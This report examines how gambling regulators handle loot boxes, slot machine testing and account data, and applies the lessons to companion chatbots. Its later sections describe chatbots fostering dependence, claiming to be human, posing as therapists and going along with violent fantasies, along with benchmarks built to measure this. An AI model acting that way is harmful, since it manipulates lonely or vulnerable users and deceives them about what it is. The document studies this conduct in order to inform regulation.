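In April 2018, the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that certain loot boxes were illegal gambling. Belgian law defines a game of chance as one with a stake, an element of chance and a possible win or loss. *The forbidden Apple* (Verbeke, 2025) explains that the commission counted virtual items as winnings because players value them, even if nobody can exchange them for cash. Companies can't get a licence for paid loot boxes in Belgium, so the decision amounted to a ban.

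Four years later, *Breaking Ban* (Xiao, 2023) found loot boxes in 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium. In Britain, where loot boxes were legal, *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) had found them in 77 of the top 100 a year earlier.

The Belgian count depends partly on how loot boxes are defined. Karhulahti questioned the coding of Wild Rift during peer review, though the assessment published afterward, *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* (Karhulahti, 2022), treats the finding as important. In Wild Rift, money buys a season pass, further play earns energy, and the energy opens the boxes. The sample also included 15 social casino games, in which players bet virtual chips that they can't cash out. Without those 15, at least 67 games would still have had loot boxes.

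The ban did lead Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix to stop selling loot boxes in Belgium, according to MCV/UK's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*. Xiao argues that games that ignore the ban can replace those that withdraw. A reviewer replied that fans of a withdrawn game might stop playing instead. The audit can't show whether Belgians now spend less on loot boxes, because it counted games and did not measure spending, and nobody had run the same audit before the ban.

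After the study came out, Belgium's justice minister admitted that the commission lacked the money to enforce the ban and that Apple's store alone had more than a million games, according to *What did players think about Belgium's 'ban' on loot boxes?* (Xiao and Denoo, 2023). The paper also describes two games that blocked Belgian purchases by checking the player's IP address, which a VPN can disguise.

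At an hour per game, one person working full time could have checked the top 100 games within three weeks and found most of the conspicuous violations for the commission. Checking a million games would take that person more than 500 years. Prosecuting foreign companies would have cost more than finding the violations. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* reports that in December 2024 the commission conceded that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce" and concluded that a ban was not desirable.

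### Odds that companies disclose but hide

China has required companies to publish loot box odds since May 2017. In *Gaming the system*, Xiao, Henderson and colleagues (2021) examined the top 100 iPhone games there in June 2020 and found loot boxes in 91. Of these, 87 gave the odds, but only five displayed them automatically on the purchase page. Chinese rules let companies put the odds on a website instead, and did not specify the size or wording of the button that leads to them. British gambling operators similarly used a vague rule to move return-to-player figures to help screens.

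Xiao and Park (2025), in *Better than industry self-regulation*, compared the Chinese result with the results of audits in three other countries. All four audits checked one loot box per game.

| Country and date | Basis of the requirement | Games with loot boxes that gave odds |
|---|---|---|
| China, mid-2020 | A specific law | 95.6% |
| South Korea, early 2024 | A specific law, just in force | 84.4% |
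| Britain, mid-2021 | Apple's rules for its store | 64.0% |
| Netherlands, mid-2024 | General consumer law, as the regulator reads it | 34.9% |

The Dutch figure is so low partly because almost a quarter of the games were social casinos. Among the other games, the figure was 48.4%, still the lowest of the four. Dutch and European regulators had argued that consumer law already required companies to disclose the odds, but had not penalised those that didn't. A legal duty alone therefore doesn't guarantee better compliance than a voluntary rule.

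It is also unclear how much players benefit when companies do disclose the odds. Xiao surveyed Chinese players and found that 84.6% of loot box buyers had seen the odds, but only 19.3% of those said they spent less as a result. About 10% said they spent more.

### What a 1% chance costs

An item with a 1% chance in a $2.50 box costs $250 on average, as in the earlier example, but some players pay far more. The chance of still not having the item after *n* boxes is 0.99ⁿ, so 37% of players don't have it after 100 boxes. Half of players need 69 boxes or more. One in ten still doesn't have it after 229 boxes, at a cost of $572.50, and one in a hundred doesn't have it after 458, at a cost of $1,145.

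The stated chance may also be for a category of items rather than the particular item the player wants. If a game gives a 1% chance of a "legendary" item, and there are 20 equally likely legendary items, the chance of getting a particular one is 0.05%. The average cost of getting it is then $5,000. For this reason, South Korean law requires games to state the odds for each item, but only 54 of the 76 games that gave odds in Xiao and Park's audit did so.

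Many games also have a "pity timer", which guarantees a rare item after a set number of purchases. If the 90th box is certain to contain the wanted item, nobody pays more than $225, and the average falls to about 60 boxes, or $149. But the guarantee also gives players a reason to keep buying, because someone who has opened 80 boxes without success is close to a certain win. A losing streak at a slot machine doesn't bring a win any closer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that players might come to expect the same guarantee from gambling, though nobody has tested this. In South Korea, 47 games disclosed a pity timer, but only 12 listed the items it could produce and the chance of each.

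### Nexon and false odds

Auditors record the odds that a company states, which may be false. Suppose a company states a 1% chance of getting an item and the real chance is 0.5%. A tester who opened 100 boxes would find an average of one item at the stated odds and half an item at the real odds, a difference too small to detect reliably. The tester would need to open about 2,000 boxes to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. That would cost $5,000 for one item in one game.

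Investigators with access to company records don't have this problem. In January 2024, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon, one of the country's largest game companies, 11.6 billion won (about $8.9 million) for misleading players of MapleStory about their odds. Internal documents revealed the deception. For example, one paid item had a 1.8% chance of raising a player's equipment to the top grade until Nexon cut the chance to 1% without telling players. The average number of purchases needed rose from 56 to 100.

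From 2017, South Korea's game industry ran its own disclosure scheme, whose operator regularly reported compliance above 90%. Companies could count as compliant even if the odds they published were false, and those that ignored the scheme faced few penalties beyond being named publicly. The American game Dota 2 stayed on the list of offenders for more than five years.

The law made disclosure compulsory from 22 March 2024. Xiao and Park sampled games that day and audited them over the following weeks, so compliance may have improved since. Some companies had made only a token effort. The "probability information" button in EA Sports FC Mobile led to an error page, and another game referred players to an online forum that they could not fully use without a Korean identity check.

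South Korea's ratings board, the GRAC, checks games for compliance. In the first 100 days, it reviewed 1,255 cases and asked for 266 corrections, of which companies made 185. The government then issued formal orders in five of the remaining cases, all involving foreign companies, and none of those companies had complied by July 2024. The maximum penalty for ignoring an order is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about $14,500), a trivial sum for a large publisher.

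The board also acts on complaints, and 49% of those it received alleged that a company had manipulated the odds. Players are well placed to notice this because together they open far more boxes than any inspector could. Players of the card game Hearthstone, for example, discovered an undisclosed pity timer by analysing large samples of their own purchases.

### Britain's voluntary code

In 2022, the British government decided to let the game industry regulate its own loot boxes before considering a law. Ukie, the industry's trade body, published 11 principles in July 2023 and gave companies a year to comply. It told mobilegamer.biz that companies that failed to comply could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores.

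Xiao and Lund tested three of the principles on the top 100 iPhone games of 18 January 2024, and again on the top 100 of 18 July, when the one-year implementation period ended. The testers gave their age as 17.

| What the game does | January sample | July sample |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a parent's consent before a minor buys a loot box | 0% | 0% |
| Mentions loot boxes on its App Store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
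| Gives odds for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| Gives odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |

The last two rows show how much the measured compliance rate depends on the method. An audit that checked every loot box put compliance in July at 8.6%, while one that stopped at the first box with odds would have put it at 63%. The high rates in China and South Korea might also have been lower if the testers had checked more than one box per game.

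A few games turned away anyone who said they were under 18. If these checks count as protecting minors, July compliance with the consent rule rises to 12.5%. But players could get past most of them by giving a different answer, and Coin Master offered only a button marked "confirm".

Ukie rejected the study and took its concerns to the government (Figueiredo, 2025). Before the audit began, it had objected that the test of parental consent ignored controls built into the phone. Apple's "Ask to Buy", for example, lets parents approve every purchase a child makes. The objection to the 0% figure is reasonable, since children whose parents use the setting have some protection. However, the request usually shows only that the child wants to buy gems, and the parent gets no further notice when the child spends them on loot boxes. The objection also doesn't apply to the results for store pages and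 odds.

The audit also tested enforcement. In June 2024, Xiao sent Ukie and the government a list of 81 games that broke the rules on store pages or odds, with screenshots. All 81 stayed on the App Store. Of the 72 games that still sold loot boxes and had not mentioned them on their store page, 11 added a notice. None of the 70 games with missing odds disclosed all of them.

Only two games met both requirements, and Britain's advertising regulator had earlier ruled against each game's publisher for failing to disclose loot boxes. The publisher of F1 Clash, one of the two games, changed the game's page because of such a ruling, which followed a complaint from Xiao. The regulator, which could investigate a particular game and publish a decision, achieved more than Ukie, which could not fine or remove anyone.

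### Warning labels

Since 2020, age-rating bodies in North America and Europe have offered the label "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" for games with loot boxes. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) found that 71% of popular games with loot boxes on the Google Play Store did not carry it. Apple's store had no such label.

Many of the games without the label did not break the rating system's rules, because on Google Play it was required only for games submitted after February 2022. But the highest-earning games tend to be old. Of the 83 games with loot boxes in Britain's top 100 in January 2024, 66 were still in the top 100 six months later. A rule that exempts existing products can therefore miss most of such a market for years, even if every new game complies.

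### Designs and rulings that defeat a definition

In May 2012, Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency announced that a kind of loot box called "complete gacha" broke an existing ban on prizes for collecting matching cards, and the large companies dropped the design. Players bought random items and won a rare prize if they collected a full set. With ten equally likely items, completing the set takes about 29 purchases on average, and the last item alone takes ten, so each new item cost the most when players were nearly finished.

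Ordinary gacha, which has no set to complete, remained legal. Companies then used designs such as "step-up" gacha, which improves the odds or adds a bonus with each purchase, and "box" gacha, in which the player draws from a fixed stock until it runs out. Box gacha at least limits what a player can spend on an item. The ban removed an especially costly design but did little to reduce the overall sale of random items.

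In 2019, the Dutch gambling regulator imposed penalties of up to €10 million on EA over packs of random players in its FIFA football games. The country's highest administrative court overturned the penalties in March 2022, and EA did not have to redesign anything. The court reasoned that the packs were not a separate game of chance because people obtain and use them within a football game that depends on skill. Belgium's regulator, using a broader definition of a game of chance, had treated similar packs as illegal.

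South Korea's regulator created a gap in its own rule. If players can enter a dungeon free a few times a day and buy tickets for extra attempts, the regulator treats loot boxes found there as free, even when the player paid to enter. Companies can therefore easily get their loot boxes reclassified as free by selling tickets instead of the boxes themselves. Xiao and Park object that this rewards companies for making their loot boxes more complicated.

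### Brazil, the United States and new age ratings

Partly because of such disputes, governments have turned to rules that don't depend on the definition of gambling. *Loot box State of Play 2023* (Xiao, 2023) describes a shift towards consumer law, disclosure and age ratings. Brazil's law on children's safety online, in force since March 2026, bans loot boxes in games that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to play. The ban avoids the Dutch problem but makes players' age the main issue. In Britain's July sample, 39 of the 100 games asked players' age, and all 39 accepted whatever the player entered.

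The United States has no federal loot box law, but the Federal Trade Commission has used its general powers against Cognosphere, the publisher of Genshin Impact. In a January 2025 settlement, which binds only that company, Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million, disclose its odds and stop selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. It also has to let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, which makes the price easier to see than when they pay through a series of virtual currencies.

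New York's attorney general sued Valve in 2026, alleging that loot boxes in Counter-Strike 2 and other games are illegal gambling. Players can sell Valve's items for money, so the state has a stronger argument that the items are winnings than it would have against most mobile games. For the same reason, a ruling against Valve might not apply to those games.

In June 2026, PEGI, Europe's main age-rating body, began rating new games with paid random items 16 by default. Previously, a football game with loot boxes could be rated 3. But loot boxes are most common in mobile games, and Apple's store uses its own ratings. The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act could bring wider rules.

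### App stores and paid inspectors

App stores can remove a foreign company's game from a whole country's phones, which most national regulators can't do. South Korea's ratings board planned to ask Apple and Google to do this when companies ignored its orders. But the stores take a commission on purchases, so they lose money when they remove a popular game.

Legal liability could change that incentive. A Belgian man who had spent €67,813 on loot boxes in a few months of 2021 sued Apple for damages. In January 2025, a court in Antwerp found that Apple had broken Belgian gambling law by offering and promoting the game that contained them, according to Bird & Bird's *In-Game Loot Boxes*. The court then asked the EU's Court of Justice about Apple's liability, since European law generally protects a company that hosts illegal content without knowing about it. Verbeke thinks Apple might have lost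 that protection, because it reviews every app and handles the payments. Apple settled before the Court of Justice answered.

Without that kind of liability, someone else has to check compliance. Within 100 days, South Korea's paid inspectors had got companies to make 70% of the corrections they requested. In Britain, Xiao supplied the evidence for free, but no authority was responsible for acting on it, and no game disclosed all its missing odds.

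Some rules for companion chatbots would be as easy to audit as a loot box label. A tester could register as a 15-year-old, chat for a little over three hours and note whether the break reminder appears. Testing 100 apps this way would take about 300 hours. Auditing a rule against designing a chatbot to prolong conversations would be more like the Nexon case. The best evidence would be in the company's documents, and an inspector would need the legal power to demand them.

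## Testing before release in slot machine laboratories and chatbot benchmarks

South Korean investigators read Nexon's internal documents and found that the company had misstated its odds. Slot machine regulators require the equivalent documents before a machine goes on sale. Researchers have recently built chatbot tests that could support a similar system for companion chatbots, though companions differ from slot machines in ways that make them much harder to test.

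### How a slot machine gets approved

Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026), only a licensed manufacturer can apply for approval of a new machine. A private laboratory tests the machine at the manufacturer's expense. The laboratory must be registered with the state and have no financial interest in any gambling company. The board can also take apart up to two working models.

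Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private testing company, writes standards and applies them. GLI says that many governments use its standards as a starting point for their own rules. The Maine Gambling Control Unit, for example, adopted GLI-11, the standard for casino machines, as part of its requirements for electronic bingo. A manufacturer sends GLI the complete source code, the list of symbols on each reel, the table of payouts, the payback calculations and a program for testing the random number generator.

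With a slot machine's reel layout and pay table, a laboratory can work out the payback percentage exactly. Suppose a machine has three reels with 20 equally likely positions each, which makes 8,000 possible outcomes. One outcome pays 2,000 times the stake, 50 pay 40 times and 300 pay 10 times. If every outcome came up once, the machine would take in 8,000 stakes and pay out 7,000, a payback of 87.5%, which is above Nevada's minimum of 75%. Someone without the table would need nearly 20 million spins to measure the payback to within one percentage point, because so much depends on the rare jackpot. At 600 spins an hour, that would take almost four years of continuous play.

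The calculation holds only if the outcomes are equally likely. Ontario's standard, AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs*, requires random numbers to be evenly distributed, independent of one another and unpredictable. Neither the size of a bet nor the player's history may influence them.

The laboratory also confirms that the source code it reviewed produces the software in the machine, and records a digital signature for each file. The signature is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if even one character does. An inspector can therefore check whether a machine in a casino still runs the approved software. The manufacturer needs written permission to change anything that affects play. GLI (2018) requires a new test of the random number generator even when a manufacturer only moves it to a different processor.

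The system works because regulators have defined what they want to control, which is fairness, and the program stays the same after the test. But fairness is only loosely related to harm. A machine that pays back Nevada's minimum of 75% and takes a $1 bet every six seconds costs its player an average of $150 an hour, and the regulation's minimum standards limit neither the size of the bet nor the speed of play. Under the regulation, approval is not a certification of a machine's "safety".

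Nevada also exempts graphics, sound and animation from approval unless players need them to understand the game. A manufacturer could therefore probably add misleading winning sounds, without approval, to spins that pay out less than the player bet.

Laboratories could test more of these features if regulators asked them to. GLI's standard already had a rule on near misses in 2000, when GLI removed a 9-to-1 ratio from it because the ratio held back one type of technology more than the others (GLI, 2000). A laboratory can also check Britain's minimum spin time for online slots, or its ban on celebrating losses disguised as wins, as easily as a payback percentage.

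### Benchmarks for attachment

A companion chatbot has no table of outcomes, so testers have to sample its replies. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or simulated conversations with a method for scoring the answers. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to detect six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including attempts to keep the user talking and claims to have human qualities. Its results cover older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they provide little evidence about today's products. A later benchmark, *INTIMA*, has 368 prompts based on how people describe their relationships with chatbots. It reports that most replies from the models tested did more to encourage companionship than to set boundaries.

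INTIMA scores a single reply to a single message, which misses much of what happens in a relationship. AnthroBench tracked 14 human-like behaviours over five-turn conversations. For nine of them, at least half of the cases first appeared after the opening turn.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversations to 12 turns and used an AI to play users who become steadily more attached. One of these users, Ray, a recently widowed retiree, starts by looking for something to do. Depending on the version of the test, he then begins to treat the chatbot as a person, express affection for it, rely on it for decisions, or do all three. In a control version he does none of these. An AI judge scores each reply from 0 (sets a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). The study included 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use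 in April 2026.

| Model | Accepts being treated as a person | Returns affection | Encourages dependence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
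| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Grok, older fast version | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These averages include the control conversations, so they understate how the models respond to an attached user. When the user escalated in all three ways, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. One Grok model told a user to "come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments". Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that the scores depend mostly on training choices the company could change.

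The judge and the simulated user were both Claude models. A second judge, GPT-5.2, put the eight models in almost the same order, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. The size of the differences is much less certain. The highest score was 7.1 times the lowest according to the first judge and 2.4 times according to the second. The judges also disagreed on 10 of 24 tests of whether a particular kind of pressure raised a model's score. The control conversations averaged 0.29 with one judge and 1.21 with the other. If a regulator set a maximum of 1, an ordinary conversation would pass easily or fail depending on which judge scored it.

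*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 28 models support people. Its simulated users, trained on real conversations, reveal more about themselves only if the chatbot earns their trust. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in English, with 8.27 and 8.24 out of 10. All three models designed for role-play finished in the bottom five. So did GPT-4o, which came second to last in both English and Chinese, although its users had campaigned to save it. People can evidently become attached to a model that scores badly on support. Liu and colleagues warn that "a high score is no safety warrant", and a model that scores well could also be harder to give up.

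The AI judges rated models from their own company 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than other judges did, which is more than the gap between the top two models. The team adjusted the ranking for differences between judges, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a test of how companions use their memories, found a similar pattern with two AI judges, and a repeat of the comparison with human judges is planned.

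Even 20 turns is short compared with a relationship. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied Reddit posts) simulated 30 days of use with memory. They tested six models on simulated users aged 3 to 29 and scored each day's conversation for safety. They conclude that short tests overstate safety and that results stabilize only after about 20 days, or 140 turns.

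Longer tests are worth running, but this one provides little evidence that the models got worse. Its main measure is the share of trials in which the average score so far is at least as high as the first day's score, so it starts at 100% by definition. If a model's safety never changed but its daily scores varied at random, about half the trials would start with a better day than usual, and the share would fall to roughly 50% as the averages settled. The six models averaged 47% on day 30, close to that level.

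### Audits of real apps

Most benchmarks test a model directly, without the characters, memory, notifications and shop that a companion app adds. In the winter of 2025–26, DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the French university SciencesPo, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, tested three apps over six weeks. The testers posed as a man looking for a girlfriend on Replika, a woman in a violent relationship on Character.AI and a lonely minor on Snapchat's My AI.

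The Character.AI bot presented itself as a therapist and alternated between claiming professional standing and admitting it had none. It promised to keep the woman's secrets and did not direct her to emergency help when she described violence, danger to a child and suicidal thoughts. My AI refused romance and referred the minor to crisis services, though it sometimes ended conversations abruptly. Replika also gave helpline numbers after a mention of suicide. But it started romantic scenes while still set to "friend", and it awarded points for every message, with more for longer ones.

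The length of the test mattered most on Replika. At first the bot tried to talk the man out of fantasies about kidnapping and violent pranks. Over the following weeks it went along with them more and eventually contributed ideas. A tester who stopped after one session would have missed this change.

The audit is less useful for comparing the apps. Each persona used only one of them, so My AI may have seemed safer partly because its user was a child. The testers also improvised, which made the conversations more realistic but impossible to repeat exactly.

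The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin audited five apps in 2026 and counted 276 dark patterns (designs that steer users against their own interests) and 171 human-like features. One app, Linky, did not distinguish its characters' messages from those of other human users. The totals are hard to turn into a standard because they depend on how finely the auditors divide up a screen, and because one serious feature may matter more than ten trivial ones.

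Whether a chatbot claims to be human is a narrower question and easier to audit. For *The Ticker Tape*, published by the Foundation for Information Policy Research, Phillips asked bots on several apps in November 2026 whether they were human. Two characters on Character.AI, one on Kindroid and one on Nastia said they were, and the Nastia bot described itself as "fully flesh and blood". A Nomi bot said it was fairly sure it was human. Pi and a second Nastia bot said they were not.

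Some of these bots were playing characters. Few people who choose to chat with a bot playing Oscar Wilde will believe that he is alive, and a regulator would have to decide whether an answer given in character breaks a rule such as Washington's ban on claims to be human. The transcripts also include only one or two answers from each bot, so they show that such claims still occur but not how often.

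### What a companion test could borrow

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester has to ask it repeatedly. If a bot admits to being an AI in 300 out of 300 separate conversations, the tester can be 95% confident that it claims to be human less than 1% of the time. If a million users asked, a 1% rate would still produce 10,000 false answers. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues of how apps reply to goodbyes, with 200 replies per app, comes close to this kind of test.

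Updates are a bigger obstacle. Nevada can exempt a slot machine's sounds and pictures from approval because they don't change the odds, but a companion's tone is most of what the customer is paying for. A company could record a digital signature for its model, along with the character's instructions and settings. But many apps rent their models, and an app company can report changes to a rented model only if the supplier tells it about them. Replika used to state in its terms that it ran its own models, but by March 2026 the terms referred to outside suppliers. None of the five apps in the Dublin audit disclosed which models it used.

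Regulators could require companies to log every change to the model, the characters, the memory and the notifications, and to retest after the largest changes. GLI's list of changes that require a new test is a useful precedent. A similar list for companions might include a new model, a new form of memory and opening the app to younger users. Approving every small update in advance would be slow and could delay safety fixes. In emergencies, Nevada allows the board's chair to approve a change orally, and the manufacturer files the paperwork within 15 days.

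Companion chatbots are harder to test than slot machines because they remember their users. Ontario forbids a player's history from influencing a slot machine's random numbers, but a companion is designed to use its history with the user. After a month, two customers may have very different products, and a tester with a new account would see neither. Companies could give regulators test accounts that already contain months of simulated conversation. Inspectors would also need to see the company's own experiments and question the people who ran them. The Nevada Gaming Control Board has "immediate and unfettered access" to testing laboratories, and every manufacturer must have someone available who understands how its machines work.

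Simulated users could then talk to each new version for several weeks. Nobody knows what benchmark score indicates harm, so comparing each version with the previous one would be more informative than setting a pass mark. The regulator should keep some of the simulated users secret, since a company could otherwise train its model to score well on the test. It should also have people check a sample of the AI judges' scores.

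But a simulated user can't become dependent. Ray is instructed to grow more attached whatever the chatbot replies, so the test measures how the bot treats an attached person, not whether it makes people attached. Measuring attachment requires real users. Nevada can order a field test of a new machine in a casino for up to 180 days, during which the manufacturer may not alter it without permission. A companion chatbot company could similarly compare a new version with the old one in a six-month randomised trial of adult volunteers. Because such a trial is slow, a regulator might reserve it for features likely to increase use, such as letting the bot start conversations.

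## Account data on who pays and who is targeted

Researchers need account and payment records to find out which customers supply the money and how the company treats them, whereas a laboratory can test a slot machine without knowing who will play it. Gambling has the most evidence of this kind and companion chatbots have very little, although Character.AI's bankruptcy has recently made some of its finances public.

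### How much machine revenue comes from problem gamblers

In its 2010 report *Gambling*, Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated that about 600,000 Australians played gambling machines at least weekly. About 15% of these weekly players were problem gamblers, and this 15% accounted for roughly 40% of all the money spent on machines. Its estimates of that share ranged from 22% to 60%, because they relied on surveys and people remember their losses badly. Even the lowest estimate means that less than 1% of adults supplied more than a fifth of the revenue.

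This gives operators a strong reason to resist any rule that works. If a rule halved what problem gamblers lost and did not change what other gamblers lost, revenue would fall by about 20% at the central estimate. That helps explain why venues in Victoria did so little to promote YourPlay.

In many industries, however, a few heavy buyers account for much of the revenue, and some of them can afford what they spend. Naomi Muggleton and colleagues looked for harm more directly in *The association between gambling and financial, social and health outcomes in big financial data* (2021). They used a British bank's anonymous records on up to 6.5 million customers over as long as seven years. The top 1% of gamblers spent 58% of their income on gambling. People who gambled a larger share of their income were also more likely to use payday loans and miss mortgage payments, and the heaviest gamblers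 were about a third more likely to die during the study.

Bank records don't rely on people's memory, but they miss cash fed into a machine. A payment to a betting site is only a deposit, some of which the customer may later withdraw. The study also can't separate cause from effect, because gambling can push someone into debt, and people already in debt may gamble in the hope of getting out of it.

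### Are heavy loot box buyers rich?

*Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close, Spicer and colleagues, 2021) combined earlier surveys of 7,767 loot box buyers and found that spending rose with problem gambling scores but had almost no relationship with earnings. The top 5% spent more than $100 a month each and supplied about half of the revenue, and roughly a third of them scored as problem gamblers. The study concluded that the industry profits disproportionately from people at risk and not from high earners. That conclusion contradicts a common defence that the biggest spenders, whom game companies call "whales", are well-off adults with an expensive hobby.

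That is good evidence against the simplest version of the defence, but it doesn't establish that most whales are in trouble. About two-thirds of them did not score as problem gamblers, and $100 a month is 3% of a $40,000 income. Earnings are also a poor measure of wealth for a student whose parents pay the bills. The players reported their own spending, and some may have had loot boxes in mind when they answered questions about gambling, which would inflate the correlation. Publishers could settle most of this by matching purchase records to income data, but they have little reason to do so.

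### What companies do with the records

Gambling companies use account data to decide whom to encourage. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes this practice in *Addiction by Design* (2012), which is based on years of fieldwork in Las Vegas. Players insert a loyalty card to collect points, which gives the casino a record of every bet. Harrah's used these records to estimate how much a particular player could lose before leaving unhappy. When a player approached that "pain point", the casino could send an employee called a "luck ambassador" with a meal voucher or free credit, although the same records would also have let it suggest a break.

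British bookmakers did something similar through VIP schemes, which gave customers who lost heavily a personal account manager, free bets and tickets to sporting events. In one extreme case, VIPs were 2% of a company's customers and supplied 83% of its deposits, according to Gambling Commission figures that the Guardian reported in 2020.

Since October 2020, operators have had to confirm that a customer can afford the spending, and look for signs of harm, before offering VIP treatment. They must keep checking afterwards and make a named senior executive responsible for the scheme. The Commission said membership had already fallen by about 70% under an industry code introduced that year. This is a large change in how companies treat heavy losers, but it doesn't show how much less those customers lost, because they can leave the scheme, keep betting and still receive bonus offers that go to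 everybody.

### Profiling in the English courts

A gambler known as RTM, who used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019, later sued the company over such targeting under data protection law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes his complaint that the company had used extensive data for "personalised and targeted marketing which he could not handle". *High Court rules against Sky Betting & Gaming in data protection claim* (Brick Court Chambers, 2025) reports that the court found in January 2025 that he had not validly consented to the company's cookies or marketing emails. The judge accepted that he had the mental capacity to consent and wanted the emails, perhaps even craved them, but she placed him in a small group of people whose gambling had left them unable to decide freely.

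The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 21 April 2026. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, Warby (2026) described the main question as what a company must prove to establish consent. The court decided that the test is objective, so a customer's private state of mind does not undo an otherwise valid agreement. A lack of mental capacity is still relevant, but vulnerability is not. SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* reports that the company's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem is also irrelevant to consent.

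The case now returns to the High Court (SBC News, *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court*, 2026). Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks some of the appeal judges' side remarks may have opened a different line of argument. British law separately requires companies to use personal data fairly, whatever a customer has agreed to, so fairness is one obvious ground for future claims.

In November 2026, the High Court also rejected a negligence claim by the family of Luke Ashton against the company behind Betfair. Ashton, a Betfair customer with a gambling disorder, died by suicide in 2021, and an inquest later heard that the company's software had rated him as low risk. *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the court did not interpret the regulator's code as creating a duty of care that individuals can enforce. *Ashton suicide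 ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) reports a lawyer's view that the ruling narrows the circumstances in which a court will treat an operator as having known about a disorder.

For now, British gamblers depend mostly on the regulator for protection from targeting. Payday borrowers had a stronger position because they could take complaints about unaffordable loans to the ombudsman, and their claims helped cause Wonga's collapse. A bookmaker has to infer distress from a pattern of bets, but a companion chatbot's user may state it directly. Under the appeal court's reasoning, such a statement would not invalidate the user's consent to marketing, though it could make it harder for the company to deny in a negligence case that it knew about the distress.

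### Spending checks

Spending checks use account data to protect customers. Since February 2025, British online gambling operators have had to check any customer whose deposits, minus withdrawals, exceed £150 in 30 days for public signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy or unpaid court debts. Most customers don't notice the check, but it doesn't reveal income, and it can miss someone who has just lost a month's rent for the first time, because they may have no court record.

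The government therefore proposed a deeper assessment, using credit data, for losses of £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days, and the Gambling Commission began a pilot in 2024. Many gamblers object to a bookmaker examining their finances, and the racing industry has warned that checks will drive large bettors to unlicensed sites. The thresholds apply at each company separately, so a gambler can deposit £140 a month at each of five sites, £700 in total, without triggering even the basic check. Operators could detect this by pooling their data, but that would further reduce gamblers' privacy.

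### Self-exclusion registers

GAMSTOP, Britain's register for online gambling, lets people bar themselves from every licensed site for six months, a year or five years. It began in 2018, and the Gambling Commission made it compulsory for operators in March 2020. By 2025 more than half a million people had registered. Not all of those exclusions are still active, but the number is large compared with the uptake of voluntary limits. Signing up takes one decision, often made straight after a bad loss, and the user can't reverse it before the period ends.

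The register matches names, dates of birth, email addresses and postcodes. In 2019 the BBC found that people could get around it by changing some of these details, and operators have since had to check customers' identities before letting them bet. A more lasting problem is that people can gamble instead at unlicensed foreign casinos, which advertise themselves as "not on GAMSTOP".

An evaluation for GAMSTOP in 2021 reported that about eight in ten users had stopped gambling or cut down. That figure relies on users' own accounts, and some would have cut down anyway, because people who sign up have already decided to change. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) gives a better idea of how often people gamble while excluded. In its survey of online gamblers in Sweden, 38% of those who had used the national register had done so. Such a register can still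 be worthwhile, because the other users stayed away and even those who gambled had to look for a site.

A similar register for companion chatbots would have to identify every user, and many people use these apps because they can be anonymous. For general assistants, an exclusion that blocks only romantic or companion use would be more realistic than a full ban, because few people could accept being banned for five years from a tool they need for work.

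### How concentrated companion use is

No chatbot company has published the share of its revenue that comes from emotionally dependent users, which would be the equivalent of the Productivity Commission's figure. The nearest data are estimates of how common attachment and dependence are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, January 2026) used software to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe signs of attachment in roughly one in 1,200 and severe signs of dependence in one in 2,500. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, showed heightened emotional attachment to it.

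In an earlier analysis, from June 2025, Anthropic classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional in some way, mostly requests for advice, and fewer than 0.5% as companionship or role-play. The share of conversations understates the share of time people spend on companionship, because those conversations tend to be long. If 0.5% of conversations last ten times as long as the others, they make up nearly 5% of the total time.

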